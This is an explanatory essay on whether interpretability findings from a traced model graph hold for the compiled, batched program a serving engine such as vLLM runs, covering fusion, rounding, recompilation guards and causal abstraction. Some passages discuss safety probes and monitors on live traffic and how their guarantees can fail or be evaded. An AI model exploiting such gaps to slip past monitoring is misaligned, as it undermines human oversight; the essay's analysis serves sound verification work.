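# Do interpretability findings on a traced computation graph hold for the deployed model?

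## From model weights to the program that answers users

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a neural network arrives at its output. To study a language model, researchers usually load it into a slow, transparent program. They give the model text, read some of the numbers it computes along the way, overwrite others, and see how the answer changes.

Users' requests rarely go to the program that researchers trace. They usually go to a serving engine, which is software that runs one model for many users at once. A serving engine gets much of its speed by reorganizing the computation. It merges operations, avoids storing intermediate results, runs different code at different loads, and often keeps numbers in fewer bits. Both programs start from the same trained model, but a finding about the internal computation of one may not hold for the other.

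### One layer and one experiment

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. Like nearly all language models, it is a transformer, and each layer updates the residual stream in two steps. First, attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Then the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. Before each step, normalization rescales the input to a standard size, and after each step, the layer adds the result to the residual stream.

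The MLP is where the running example takes place. Call its normalized input x. Two weight matrices, G and U, each expand x from 4,096 numbers to 14,336, and the layer combines the two results entry by entry:

m = SiLU(Gx) × (Ux)

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. A third matrix, D, turns m back into 4,096 numbers, and the layer adds Dm to the residual stream. All the intermediate values that the model computes for a given input, including x, m and Dm, are activations.

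Suppose a researcher suspects that m in layer 16 carries information about whether a prompt asks for something dangerous. The researcher attaches a hook, a small piece of code that runs whenever the computation reaches a chosen point, and has it save a copy of m. A thousand prompts, half of them dangerous, provide enough data to train a probe. A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum and a threshold, that here predicts "dangerous" or "harmless" from m alone. If the probe also works on new prompts, the information is present in m, but this doesn't show that the model uses it.

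To test whether an activation helps cause a behavior, the researcher must intervene, which means setting the activation to a chosen value and running the rest of the model. Here the hook sets one entry of m to zero. Because the MLP's output is Dm, this removes only that entry times the matching column of D from what the layer adds to the residual stream. If the model then answers dangerous prompts it used to refuse, the entry helped cause the refusals.

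### The forms a model passes through

A model starts out as weights, a file of trained numbers, and source code, typically Python written with the PyTorch library. The simplest way to run it is eager execution, which carries out the operations one at a time in the order the Python code lists them. Each operation launches one or more kernels, which are programs that run on the GPU. Each kernel reads its inputs from the GPU's memory, does its arithmetic and writes the result back. Eager execution materializes m, meaning that it stores m in memory as a tensor (an array of numbers), because the kernel that multiplies by D has to read it from there. Other code, including the hook, can therefore access m too. The drawback of eager execution is that it moves a lot of data to and from memory.

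The model's next form is a graph, in which software records operations as nodes and the tensors that pass between them as edges. With an interpretability tool, a user can then select the node that produces m and read or replace its value. "Traced graph" here means this record, not the attribution graphs of circuit tracing, which show how learned features influence one another.

Compilers start from a similar record. *Introduction to torch.compile and How It Works with vLLM*, by Govedič, Zou and colleagues, describes how PyTorch's compiler gets one. Its front end steps through the Python code and extracts straight-line sequences of tensor operations as graphs. When it reaches an operation it cannot handle, such as writing a file to disk, it closes the current graph, lets Python run that operation, and opens a new graph. A hook that saves m to disk contains such an operation, so measuring m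 can change how the compiler divides the model into graphs.

The compiler then rewrites the graph. *Deep Learning Compilers* (Wen, Wang and Jiao, 2026) lists standard rewrites including dead code elimination, which drops any computation that does not contribute to the final output, and common sub-expression elimination, which computes a repeated expression once and reuses the result. The most important rewrite for the example is operator fusion, which merges several operations into one kernel so that the values between them are never written to memory.

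A model whose MLP runs on 8-bit numbers has to convert m to 8 bits before multiplying it by D. Without fusion, one kernel computes m and writes it to memory, and another reads it and writes the 8-bit version. vLLM, an open-source serving engine, has a compiler step that replaces the two with a single kernel. Govedič and colleagues report that this increases throughput by up to 8 percent on the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The fused kernel still computes m, a piece at a time, inside the processor, but it writes only the 8-bit version to memory, so a researcher who wants the original m has nowhere to attach the hook.

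Finally, the compiler generates the kernels. Wen and colleagues compared eager and compiled PyTorch on several small test graphs, one of which (a normalization, some gated entry-by-entry arithmetic and a residual addition) resembles the connecting parts of a transformer layer. Compiling that graph made it 4.43 times as fast and cut its peak extra memory from 128 to 32 megabytes, largely because the compiled version no longer stores some intermediate values. The outputs of the two versions differed by at most about 0.0000014, but the test used 32-bit numbers. Language models usually run in 16 bits or fewer, where each rounding step is far coarser.

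The serving engine changes the computation further. It stacks tokens from many requests into one batch, so m becomes a long table whose rows belong to different users. To save the time Python spends launching kernels, the engine can also record a sequence of launches as a CUDA graph, which the GPU then replays without running Python. An ordinary hook is Python code, so it does not run during a replay. A recorded CUDA graph fits only one batch size, as the vLLM documentation explains, so the engine records one for each size it will use. The compiler can also produce versions for particular sizes, which may use different kernels. The number of other users sending requests at a given moment can therefore determine which code computes m.

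Until recently, the standard design in vLLM was this chain from readable source through a captured graph to generated kernels. According to PyTorch's *Hardware-Agnostic Models in vLLM*, published in September 2026, the frontier models that vLLM has added in recent months all instead use "flat" definitions, which are separate model code for particular hardware, with hand-written fusions in place of the compiler's. One reason is that coding agents have become good at optimizing a specific model for a specific chip. In the sample code in vLLM's design proposal, one call between attention and the MLP adds attention's result to the residual stream, normalizes the sum and converts it to the low-precision format that the MLP expects.

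This matters for interpretability because it changes how we know that the fast program agrees with the readable one. A compiler derives the fast program from the readable one by a definite procedure, which someone could inspect or even prove correct. With a flat model, a person or a coding agent writes the fast program directly, and the evidence that the two agree comes mainly from tests.

### Why the numbers differ

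Even if every intermediate value were available in both programs, the values would not match exactly, because computers round numbers. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even integers, so 257 has to be rounded to 256 or 258.

When a computer adds 256, 1 and 1 and rounds after each step, the result depends on the order. If it adds from left to right, 256 + 1 is 257, which lies halfway between two representable numbers, and the usual tie-breaking rule rounds it to 256. Adding the other 1 gives 256 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, 1 + 1 is 2, and 256 + 2 is 258, with no rounding needed. A kernel that keeps the running total in full precision and rounds only at the end also gives 258, whatever the order.

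In the running example, each of the 4,096 entries of Dm is a sum of 14,336 products, and kernels differ in the order in which they add the products and how often they round. According to PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026), the library does not guarantee bitwise identical results for mathematically identical computations. It also does not guarantee that compiled code will reproduce eager results. In *FMAs (and softmax (and floating point)) considered harmful*, a discussion on PyTorch's developer forum, the compiler's developers note that compiled code may round less than eager code.

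A finding from one program may not hold in the other, whichever is more accurate. Less rounding often improves accuracy, and in the small sum above, the fused kernel gets the right answer while the step-by-step program does not. But a probe with a threshold at 257 would classify the two results differently.

### Two engines for one model

Researchers often study a model in a different program from the one that serves it to users. A common workflow has been to generate text in vLLM, because it is fast, and then load the same weights into Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used Python library of model implementations, for all work on the model's internals. When the Hugging Face team introduced its integration with vLLM, it similarly described Transformers as the toolkit for research and fine-tuning and vLLM as the engine for deployment at scale. Large commercial developers keep most of their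 serving software private, so the public evidence comes largely from open software like vLLM and Transformers.

Researchers switch partly for convenience and partly because the standard vLLM package does not support reading or changing activations, according to *vLLM Hook v1* (2026). Researchers have had to build add-ons to do this, and some turn optimizations off to get around the limit. The sample code in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) reads an activation from layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B inside vLLM, but it has to start the engine in eager mode because the hook would not run otherwise. The measurement then comes from a third program, which is closer to the deployed program than Transformers is. It has vLLM's layers and batching but lacks the compilation and CUDA graphs that ordinary requests go through.

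Even when the traced and deployed models share the same Python source file, they can run different operations. Hugging Face's *Transformers as modeling backend* describes how vLLM and SGLang, another serving engine, can both load a model definition directly from Transformers. But according to PyTorch, when vLLM imports such a definition, it automatically fuses parts of it and changes it to use vLLM's own layers.

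The deployed program also changes from week to week. The vLLM engine, which supports more than 1,000 model architectures and 600 types of accelerator, accepted 1,918 changes to its main code in June 2026 (vLLM, 2026). Its developers acknowledge that a change that is harmless on one chip can shift a model's outputs on another. A check run against last month's version on different hardware is therefore weak evidence about the program now answering requests.

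### The question, stated exactly

A researcher might show that the variable m in layer 16 of the traced graph predicts whether a prompt is dangerous, or that setting one entry of m to zero stops the model from refusing. Does that finding also hold for the deployed program, with its actual kernels, precision and batching?

A finding about a variable m can fail to carry over to the deployed program because m is missing there. The fused kernel that computes m and converts it to 8 bits never stores m, so the researcher can't probe it or set it to zero. The 8-bit version is available, but it is a different variable, and the researcher has established nothing about it.

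A finding can also fail to hold when the deployed model has the same variable but with a different value. Rounding alone usually changes an activation only slightly, which matters for prompts near a probe's threshold but has little effect on others. Converting weights or activations to fewer bits can change it much more.

The deployed program may instead take a different path from the one the researcher studied. A batch of one request and a batch of sixty-four can run through different kernels, and adding a hook can also change the path. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) notes that Python hooks force compiled engines onto slower execution paths. The researcher may then have measured m correctly, but in a computation that no user's request goes through.

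Comparing the two programs' outputs would not catch all of this, because programs that agree on every output can still compute different intermediate values or respond differently when someone sets m to zero.

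## What a causal claim about internals assumes

Two programs can give the same answers and still differ inside, so calling a deployed program "equivalent" to the traced graph isn't enough to show that interpretability findings hold for it. Those findings depend on at least three relations between programs, and a three-line program is enough to tell them apart.

### Three kinds of equivalence

Let A be the traced graph and B the deployed program, with outputs A(x) and B(x) on input x. Suppose some internal variables of A are paired with variables of B. For a paired variable v, let v_A(x) be its value in A on input x, and v_B(x) its partner's value in B. Let A[v ← c](x) be the output of A when a hook sets v to c and the rest of A runs as usual.

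| Relation | Exact version, for every input x | Version with a tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output equivalence | A(x) = B(x) | The outputs differ by at most ε |
| Value equivalence | A(x) = B(x), and v_A(x) = v_B(x) for every paired v | The outputs differ by at most ε, and the two values of v by at most δ |
| Intervention equivalence | A(x) = B(x), and A[v ← c](x) = B[v ← c](x) for every paired v and every value c | The outputs differ by at most ε, both in unmodified runs and after the same intervention |

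Here v can also stand for a group of variables that the researcher sets together.

Because of rounding, a serving engine can usually satisfy only the tolerance versions. The acceptable size of δ depends on how the researcher uses the value. The probe from the running example computes a weighted sum of the 14,336 entries of m and compares it with a threshold. If each entry differs between the two programs by at most δ, the weighted sum differs by at most δ times the sum of the absolute weights. If every weight has absolute value 0.01 and δ is 0.001, this bound is about 0.14. A prompt whose score is further than that from the threshold falls on the same side of it in both programs. The two programs may classify a prompt differently if its score is closer.

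A small δ doesn't guarantee a small ε either. Later layers can magnify a difference in m, and when a language model's top scores are nearly tied, even a tiny difference can change which token it chooses. Someone who wants a bound on the outputs has to establish it separately.

### A program in three lines

Consider this program:

```
h1 = relu(x)
h2 = relu(-x)
y  = h1 + h2
```

The function relu leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. On input 3, h1 is 3, h2 is 0 and y is 3. On input −3, h1 is 0, h2 is 3 and y is again 3. The program computes the absolute value of x, so a compiler may replace all three lines with y = |x|. The outputs stay the same on every input, but the new program doesn't compute h1, so a researcher who had found that h1 detects positive inputs can't probe it there.

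Now suppose that another version computes y = |x| and also computes h1 = relu(x), but only to write it to a log. On input 3, the programs compare as follows:

| Program | h1 | y | y after setting h1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Absolute value only | does not exist | 3 | no such intervention |
| Absolute value, with h1 logged | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If we pair h1 in the original with h1 in the logging version, the two versions are value equivalent on every input, even with no tolerance. A probe trained on h1 in one version gives the same results in the other. But nothing in the logging version reads h1, so setting it to zero there has no effect on y. Unmodified runs would not reveal this, no matter how many we did. This can happen in practice because compilers sometimes recompute a value instead of storing it, and a hook may then reach a copy that the output doesn't depend on.

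Intervention equivalence can also hold without value equivalence. Suppose one program computes v = x and then y = relu(v), and another computes v = relu(x) and then y = relu(v). Setting v to any number c gives y = relu(c) in both. But on inputs −3 and −5, v equals the input in the first program and 0 in the second, so a probe on v can distinguish these inputs only in the first.

The compiler in this example removes h1 altogether, so the question of what would happen if h1 were zero has no answer in the program y = |x|. Many fusions in a serving engine do less. The kernel that computes m and converts it to 8 bits still computes m inside the processor but never writes it to memory. An engineer could rewrite that kernel to set one entry of m to zero before the conversion, so the effect of zeroing that entry is well defined in the deployed program, even though an ordinary hook can't measure it.

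### What each kind of finding needs

Interpretability papers report findings of quite different strength, and some of them survive a change of program much more easily than others.

| Finding | Example | What the two programs must share |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | The model refuses a given set of prompts | Outputs, closely enough that refusals stay refusals |
| Decodability | A probe reads "dangerous" from m | Values of m, up to the probe's margin |
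| Localization | Layer 16 carries the signal and layer 10 does not | Values, or effects of interventions, at every place compared |
| Necessity | Setting one entry of m to zero stops the refusals | The effect of that intervention |
| Sufficiency | The refusals continue when everything outside a few entries is zero | The effect of setting all the other variables together |
| Steering | Adding a vector to the residual stream causes more refusals | Values, and effects over a range of settings |

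A behavioural finding requires the fewest assumptions. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes behaviour as a causal model with only two variables, in which the input causes the output. The paper illustrates the limitation of describing only behaviour with LIME, a popular method that explains a complex model by fitting a simple one to its outputs near a given input. LIME gives the same explanation for any two models with the same behaviour, even if their internals differ.

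A decodability claim can be about a particular probe or about the information the probe reads. If the deployed program stores the entries of m in a different order, the old probe fails, but a researcher can train a new one that does just as well. The information is still there whenever m can be reconstructed from what the deployed program stores. A monitoring tool with a frozen probe also needs the program to store m in the layout the probe was trained on.

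Testing sufficiency requires a closer match between the traced and deployed programs than testing necessity does. To test whether one entry of m is necessary, the researcher sets that entry to zero, so the programs have to match under only that intervention. To test whether it is sufficient, the researcher switches off everything else, so each of those other variables needs a counterpart in the deployed program, and after heavy fusion many won't have one.

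Researchers also often copy an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another, which they call activation patching or an interchange intervention. This requires both value equivalence and intervention equivalence, because both the recorded value and the effect of inserting it must match.

Steering also requires both. The hook adds to the residual stream's current value instead of replacing it with a constant, so the result depends on that value. Steering may also push activations well outside the range that any prompt produces. Two kernels that agree on ordinary values can still treat extreme ones differently, for instance if one uses a number format that clips values above a maximum.

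### When interventions on two models correspond

So far every variable has had a counterpart with the same meaning. In practice one variable may stand for several others, or for a rescaled or rounded version of one. The theory of causal abstraction covers these cases. It grew out of questions about levels of description, such as whether a model of a gas's temperature and pressure agrees with a model of its molecules. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues proposed in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) that two such models are consistent when they agree about the effects of interventions.

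The definition uses two mappings. The mapping τ translates states: given a value for every variable of a detailed model M, it returns a value for every variable of a simpler model M*. The mapping ω translates interventions on M into interventions on M*. Write M[i] for the state that M ends up in after intervention i, where choosing an input also counts as an intervention. Then M* is an exact transformation of M if

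τ(M[i]) = M*[ω(i)] for every allowed intervention i.

This commuting condition requires that intervening in the detailed model and then translating the result lead to the same state as translating the intervention and then carrying it out in the simpler model. Rubenstein and colleagues state it for probability distributions. The version here is for programs without randomness and follows Geiger and colleagues. The definition also requires that every allowed intervention on M* be the translation of some intervention on M. If one intervention on M includes another, its translation must include the other's translation.

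Total cholesterol is a standard example of a causal variable that fails. Researchers once treated it as a cause of heart disease, and their experiments gave contradictory results. The total is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart, so a model that includes only the total cannot predict both. In the three-line program, by contrast, replacing h1 and h2 with their sum does not change the output, because y depends on them only through the sum.

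The logging version fails the condition, as it should. Suppose τ matches each variable with the one of the same name, and the intervention is to run the program on 3 and set h1 to zero. The original ends with y = 0 and the logging version with y = 3, so the two routes give different results. For the program y = |x|, τ drops h1 and h2. The condition then holds for every choice of input, but setting h1 to zero has no translation in this program. So y = |x| is a correct but coarser description of the original.

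The direction of the mapping between the traced graph and the deployed program matters. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that exact transformations can be chained. If a researcher's explanation is an exact transformation of the traced graph, and the traced graph is an exact transformation of the deployed program, then the explanation also holds for the deployed program, for any intervention that both steps cover. But fusion often reverses the second step, because it can leave the deployed program with fewer stored variables than the traced graph, which makes the program the coarser of the two. The explanation and the deployed program are then separate simplifications of the traced graph, and nothing guarantees that one applies to the other.

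A causal claim also depends heavily on which interventions are allowed. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) shows that with few enough of them, completely unrelated models satisfy the original definition of an exact transformation. If two such models each run on one fixed input and no interventions are allowed, each is an exact transformation of the other, because the map τ can send every state of one model to the single state the other reaches. A test suite that only runs ordinary prompts is a stronger check because it covers many inputs, but it also includes no interventions on internal variables.

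Another of their examples is closer to the problem here. In one model, X2 copies X1. In another, X1 and X2 each copy a separate outside input, so neither affects the other. Researchers can set only X1 in the first model, and in the second they can only set both variables to the same value. If ω maps "set X1 to 0" to "set X1 and X2 to 0", the commuting condition holds, even though X1 affects X2 only in the first model.

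Beckers and Halpern's remedy is to let τ determine ω. One intervention translates into another only if τ maps the states that the first leaves possible exactly onto the states that the second leaves possible. When τ matches each variable with the variable of the same name, "set X1 to 0" can translate only into "set X1 to 0", and the false match disappears. Under the same rule, no one can rescue the logging version by declaring that setting h1 in the original corresponds to setting both h1 and y in the copy.

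### How close is close enough

Geiger and colleagues give an example small enough to check exhaustively. A network takes two pairs of shapes as input and outputs whether the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The proposed explanation is an algorithm that compares the shapes in each pair and then compares the two results. With three possible shapes in four positions, there are 81 inputs. Replacing one intermediate result with its value from a second input gives 6,561 combinations, and replacing both with values from two further inputs gives 531,441. The network passes every test because its designers set the weights by hand to ensure that it would.

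No one can enumerate the inputs of a language model, so researchers sample interventions and report a score. An approximate version of the commuting condition therefore requires choosing a distance between states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the average. Interchange intervention accuracy, a common measure, is the share of activation patches after which the network and the explanation give the same output. If every patch puts a value back into the run it came from, this score reduces to ordinary accuracy.

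The choice of statistic matters because an average can hide large differences. One example from Geiger and colleagues amounts to comparing the last digit of a sum with the sum of the last digits. The two agree unless there is a carry, and then they differ by 10. Carries occur in 45 percent of cases, so the average difference is 4.5, although no single case differs by that amount. An earlier definition by Beckers and colleagues (2019) uses the maximum instead. The maximum is the relevant number for a safety monitor that someone may try to evade.

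Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, have worked out a maximum of this kind for real language models. They compare a model not with its deployed version but with the stand-in that researchers often read in its place. Single neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train an interpretable replacement network, in which only a few features are active at a time and each has a readable label. One type, the transcoder, imitates an MLP. Another, the sparse autoencoder, reconstructs the residual stream. A transcoder is δ-equivalent to its MLP on a set R if

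every entry of MLP(r) − transcoder(r) lies between −δ and δ, for every r in R.

R is the smallest box that contains the residual streams recorded when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms. The box contains infinitely many points, so they can't be tested one by one. Instead, a verifier treats the difference between the two networks as a single network and passes the whole box through it. Where the exact set of results gets too complicated, the verifier replaces it with a slightly larger, simpler set. If the final set lies within δ of zero, the verifier has proved that the two networks differ by at most δ everywhere in the box. A search then looks for the smallest δ the verifier can prove, and an adversarial attack looks for a point where the gap is as large as possible. The true worst-case gap lies between the gap the attack finds and the proven δ.

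On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the typical provable δ was below 1 for the sparse autoencoder at layer 1, but the gap grew in later layers. The attacks also found larger gaps there, so the verifier's approximations don't explain all of the growth. Retraining the layer 6 autoencoder with the verifier's bound as part of the training goal cut the provable δ by about 90 percent. It also reduced the average number of active features from 74 to 14.

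Retraining greatly improved on a poor starting point, but the median provable δ was still about 50, for boxes that typically extend no more than 0.69 from their center in any coordinate. Of the 20 most active features on the original sentence, only two or three provably stayed in the top 20 across the box. These weak results may be partly due to GPT-2 itself, since swapping a single word for a synonym changed its predicted next token in 21 percent of cases.

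The definition is stronger than value equivalence on real inputs because it covers every point in the box, including points that no sentence produces. Its bound therefore also holds when a hook sets the layer's input to any value in the box, but only for that layer's output. Zeroing a large activation could easily move the input outside the box. To extend the guarantee to the whole model, Ladner and Althoff would have to show that each layer's possible outputs fit inside the next layer's box, and at layer 6 their boxes are about five times too small.

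In principle, the same construction could compare a traced layer with its compiled version. But the definition treats both networks as functions on real numbers, so the bound doesn't include rounding in actual kernels, which is often most of the difference between the two versions of the layer.

### Mappings that fit anything

A causal claim about a network's internals assumes a mapping from the network's states to the values in a proposed algorithm, and someone has to choose that mapping. One common way is to pair the network's state on each input with the algorithm's value on the same input. If different inputs always leave the network in different states, such a mapping exists even if the network does nothing like the algorithm.

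Interventions can't expose a wrong explanation if the researcher has too much freedom in mapping it onto the network. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, cite a result by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that, under mild assumptions, any circuit in a network counts as an implementation of the proposed explanation if any mapping is allowed. They also cite Méloux and colleagues (2025), who showed that one circuit can fit several algorithms and that several circuits can fit the same algorithm. So passing an intervention test doesn't show that an explanation is the right one.

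Limiting the mapping restores some of the test's power. Sun and Toneva built six networks by hand that detect whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four work by sorting and two by counting. They made 100 variants of each, and all 600 were at least 96 percent accurate, so accuracy alone could hardly separate the sorting networks from the counting ones. They then scored how similar the networks' internal states were, allowing only linear mappings between them. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting networks and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks.

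A natural reply to Sutter and colleagues is that the step from traced graph to deployed program requires no search for a mapping, because the compiler supplies one. It turned a particular node of the graph into particular code. The mapping is usually simple, such as a copy, a reordering or a conversion to fewer bits, and no one tuned it to make an experiment succeed.

The reply removes the free choice of mapping, but a fixed mapping can still be wrong. In the logging version, the obvious mapping pairs h1 with h1, and the commuting condition fails. Fixing the mapping in advance makes the condition a real test, but someone still has to run it.

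The mapping may also have gaps. If a program computes relu(x) twice under two names, common sub-expression elimination keeps only one copy, and an intervention on just one of the names can no longer be translated. In vLLM's flat models, the fusions are written by hand, so no compiler generates a mapping. Someone has to propose one afterwards, which brings back some of the free choice.

The compiler also does not check the step from the traced graph to the explanation. If a researcher used an overly flexible mapping in that step, even a perfect compiler would preserve a worthless explanation as faithfully as a good one. If two explanations fit the traced graph equally well, both will fit the deployed program.

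### What "the model" refers to

Even people who agree on a mapping and a tolerance may disagree about what a finding applies to. For some purposes "Llama 3.1 8B" seems to mean the computation its weights define, and for others the program that runs when a request comes in.

The case for the computation defined by the weights goes like this:

1. Training fixes the weights, and the weights and architecture together fix a series of mathematical operations.
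2. Engineers judge every program that serves the model by how closely it reproduces the results of those operations.
3. Interpretability tries to explain what training produced, such as a tendency to refuse.
4. So a finding is about those operations, and an engine's deviations from them are implementation errors.

Premise 1 has to refer to operations, not just a function. Strictly, a function only pairs inputs with outputs, so the three-line program and y = |x| are the same function, and that function contains no h1. The best defense of the premise is that m is not an arbitrary intermediate value. The trained matrices G and U produce it, the trained matrix D uses it, and a nonlinear step in between prevents a compiler from multiplying the matrices together. A program that uses these weights will therefore normally have to compute something very close to m.

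This view also lets findings remain valid for a reasonable time. Serving engines change from week to week, and the kernels can vary with the number of users. If every variation counted as a new model, a finding could stop applying within days, and two people sending the same prompt a minute apart might be using different models.

The case for the executed program starts from the users:

1. The outputs that help or harm people come from a program with particular kernels, precision and batching.
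2. A causal claim is about what would happen if someone changed a variable in the system that produces those outputs.
3. The computation in exact arithmetic never runs anywhere, not in training and not in the researcher's own experiments.
4. So a finding from the traced graph is about one executed program, and applying it to another requires evidence.

Premise 3 is hard to deny. A researcher who sets an entry of m to zero does so in some program, with its own kernels and rounding. Rubenstein and colleagues make a related point when they tie the interventions in a causal model to actual or hypothetical physical manipulations. For example, a monitor on live traffic blocks or allows a request based on the number that the serving engine computes, even if exact arithmetic would have given a different one.

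The two sides can agree on a lot. Geiger and colleagues note that one process can be described precisely both as bits in computer hardware and as the assembly code the hardware runs. When the commuting condition holds between the traced graph and the deployed program, it makes little difference which we call the model.

The two views give different answers when the commuting condition fails. Suppose a low-precision version of a model no longer refuses when the entry of m is active. On the first view, the finding is still true and the engine runs a poor copy of the model, while on the second, the finding is false of the model that people use. The first view is reasonable for someone who studies what training does to a network, but not for a safety claim about users' requests, because the poor copy answers those requests. Anyone who makes such a claim has to show that the commuting condition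 holds, within a stated tolerance, between the traced graph and the program that served the request, for the interventions that support the finding.

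## Graph capture and recompilation: which computation was recorded

A compiled model usually contains several programs, so a researcher checking a finding has to know which one served the request. PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, records a model's operations under certain conditions and records them again when the conditions change. A serving engine then makes further recordings for different batch sizes. A finding from one trace covers only the requests that run the same recorded computation.

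### From Python code to a graph with conditions

The compiler does nothing until someone calls the model with real inputs. Its front end, TorchDynamo (usually called Dynamo), then turns the Python bytecode, the low-level instructions that Python executes, into a graph. According to PyTorch's *Dynamo Core Concepts* (2025), Dynamo also produces bytecode for Python work that can't go into the graph (such as appending to a list) and a set of guards. Guards are conditions that held during recording, and the runtime checks them before it reuses the graph.

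*Inside torch.compile Guards* (Jain, 2025) lists the guards for a tiny model that normalizes its input and adds two settings, 2 and 5. The graph contains these settings as fixed numbers, so two guards check that they are still 2 and 5. Other guards check that the input is a 32-bit tensor of shape 4 by 8 and that eps, a small constant in the normalization, is still 0.00001. An 8-by-8 input fails the shape guard, so Dynamo records and compiles the function again.

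Each function therefore builds up a list of compiled programs P₁, P₂, … with guard sets G₁, G₂, … At every call the runtime goes through the list in order and runs the first program whose guards all pass. With input x and surrounding Python state s, which includes settings like eps, that is

P_k, where k is the smallest i such that G_i(x, s) holds.

If no guard set passes, Dynamo compiles a new program, up to a default limit of eight. After that, it issues a warning and runs the function eagerly, except for calls that pass the guards of an existing compiled program (PyTorch, *Dealing with Recompilations*, 2025). A long experiment can therefore run partly compiled and partly eager without any change to the researcher's code.

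Varied prompt lengths alone seldom exhaust the recompilation limit, because after the first shape mismatch Dynamo tries to record a graph in which that size is a variable. But sizes 0 and 1 normally remain separate cases, so a batch of one can run a different graph from a batch of two.

Guards on shapes and settings can't determine the outcome of a condition that depends on a computed value, such as "if the sum of y is positive". Dynamo breaks the graph there, as it does for a hook that writes to disk. Python evaluates the condition, and the new graph starts on the selected branch. The other branch stays uncompiled until an input reaches it. According to an answer in the PyTorch forum thread *Does warming up the torch.compile necessarily trigger all cases?*, warm-up runs cover a whole model only if their inputs go down every branch.

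### Recording one example, or exporting one graph

PyTorch's older tracer, `torch.jit.trace`, runs a function on one example input and records the tensor operations that are executed. *PyTorch Graphs Three Ways* (2025) applies it to a function that adds 10 to a tensor if every entry is positive and otherwise subtracts 10. Tracing with [1, 2, 3] records only the addition. On [−1, −2, −3], the trace therefore returns [9, 8, 7] instead of the correct [−11, −12, −13]. PyTorch prints a warning during tracing, but the trace then runs on any input without checking which branch applies.

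This tracer is becoming obsolete. *Torch.compile support for Python 3.14 completed* reports that changes in Python 3.14 broke TorchScript, the system the tracer belongs to, and that PyTorch's developers now skip TorchScript's tests on that version and warn its users. But any interpretability tool that builds its graph by running the model on one prompt has the same limitation and may not print a warning.

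Full-graph export aims to produce one graph that can run without the original Python code. It therefore allows no graph breaks, so the developer has to remove any branch on a computed value or write it with `torch.cond`, which puts both sides into the graph. The result can still depend on the example input. Sakka, Hirsh and colleagues (2025) note in *Guard-Free Dynamic Shapes* that an example stored contiguously in memory can produce a graph that is valid only for contiguous inputs. When the branch only selects a shortcut, their remedy is to record the slower path that works for all inputs. The exported graph may then copy a tensor that eager execution would have used directly, although the numbers are the same.

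Of the three methods, torch.compile gives a researcher the most information about coverage, because its guards list the conditions under which the trace is valid.

### A branch that short prompts never reach

vLLM gives up much of this protection. It finishes compiling before it serves any request, because compiling in the middle of service would hold up the engine. By default it records one graph in which the number of tokens can vary, uses that graph for every batch size, and drops the guards. Checking guards also takes time. In one of Jain's examples, a model with many nested modules, the checks took about 0.9 milliseconds per call, and the GPU sits idle while they run.

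vLLM's debugging guide says that the engine assumes all guards are safe to drop. It also warns about code that breaks the assumption, such as a model that calls one function when the number of tokens is divisible by 128 and another when it isn't. The result can be an error, or it can be wrong output with no error at all. Sakka and colleagues, who work on the compiler, called the practice unsound in July 2025. PyTorch offers "unbacked" shapes, which never produce guards, and its developers have since made them as fast as the ordinary kind on more than 30 vLLM models, according to PyTorch's *Dynamic Shapes*. vLLM's *torch.compile integration* still lists the ordinary kind as the default, for users who accept "potential unsafe dropping of guards for maximal performance".

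Suppose a model sharpens its attention in long contexts, as some models do. Attention gives each earlier token a score, and the ratio between two tokens' weights is e raised to the difference between their scores. In this model, the code rescales the scores when the prompt length n exceeds 8,192 tokens:

```
if n > 8192:
    scores = scores * log(n) / log(8192)
```

At 65,536 tokens the factor is 16/13, or about 1.23. If two tokens' scores differ by 4, the first gets about 55 times the weight of the second without the factor and about 137 times with it.

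Suppose the researcher's thousand prompts in the running example are all shorter than 200 tokens. None is long enough to trigger the rescaling, so the traced graph doesn't contain it. The researcher finds that setting one entry of m to zero stops the model from refusing. On a 65,536-token prompt, attention passes a different mixture of information to the MLP, which changes x and m, and the researcher hasn't tested whether zeroing that entry still stops the refusal.

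Whether the factor is applied to the long prompt depends on how the graph was captured. `torch.jit.trace` leaves it out. With `torch.compile`, the branch adds the guard n ≤ 8192, the long prompt fails it, and Dynamo compiles a second graph that includes the factor. An engine that captured the short case and dropped the guard would omit the factor without raising an error. The researcher's trace would then match the deployed program, but both would differ from the model's source code.

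A careful vLLM developer would avoid this `if`, because the size that varies in vLLM's graph is the number of tokens in the current batch, not the length of a prompt. The graph also receives each token's position as an input, so the developer could compute a factor for every token with ordinary arithmetic and let it equal 1 up to position 8,192. One graph would then cover both cases, but an experiment that used only short prompts would still test only a factor of 1.

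Researchers can address this by testing prompts on both sides of each condition. To find the conditions, they can have vLLM print every guard that the compiler adds on sizes that vary. In this example, a prompt of 8,193 tokens would show that the other branch runs but would barely test the finding, because the factor at that length differs from 1 by about 0.001 percent, so researchers also need much longer prompts. The printed list omits any branch inside a custom operator, which Dynamo records as a single node without tracing its contents. vLLM wraps the whole attention operation in a custom operator, so researchers have to read the code to find the branches there.

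Most programs in the family differ much less than this. The versions for 8 and 64 tokens usually perform the same mathematical operations with different kernels, apart from some fusions that an engine uses only for small batches. A researcher with limited time should first test the branches that change the mathematics. Those branches can also contain ordinary implementation bugs that go unnoticed without testing.

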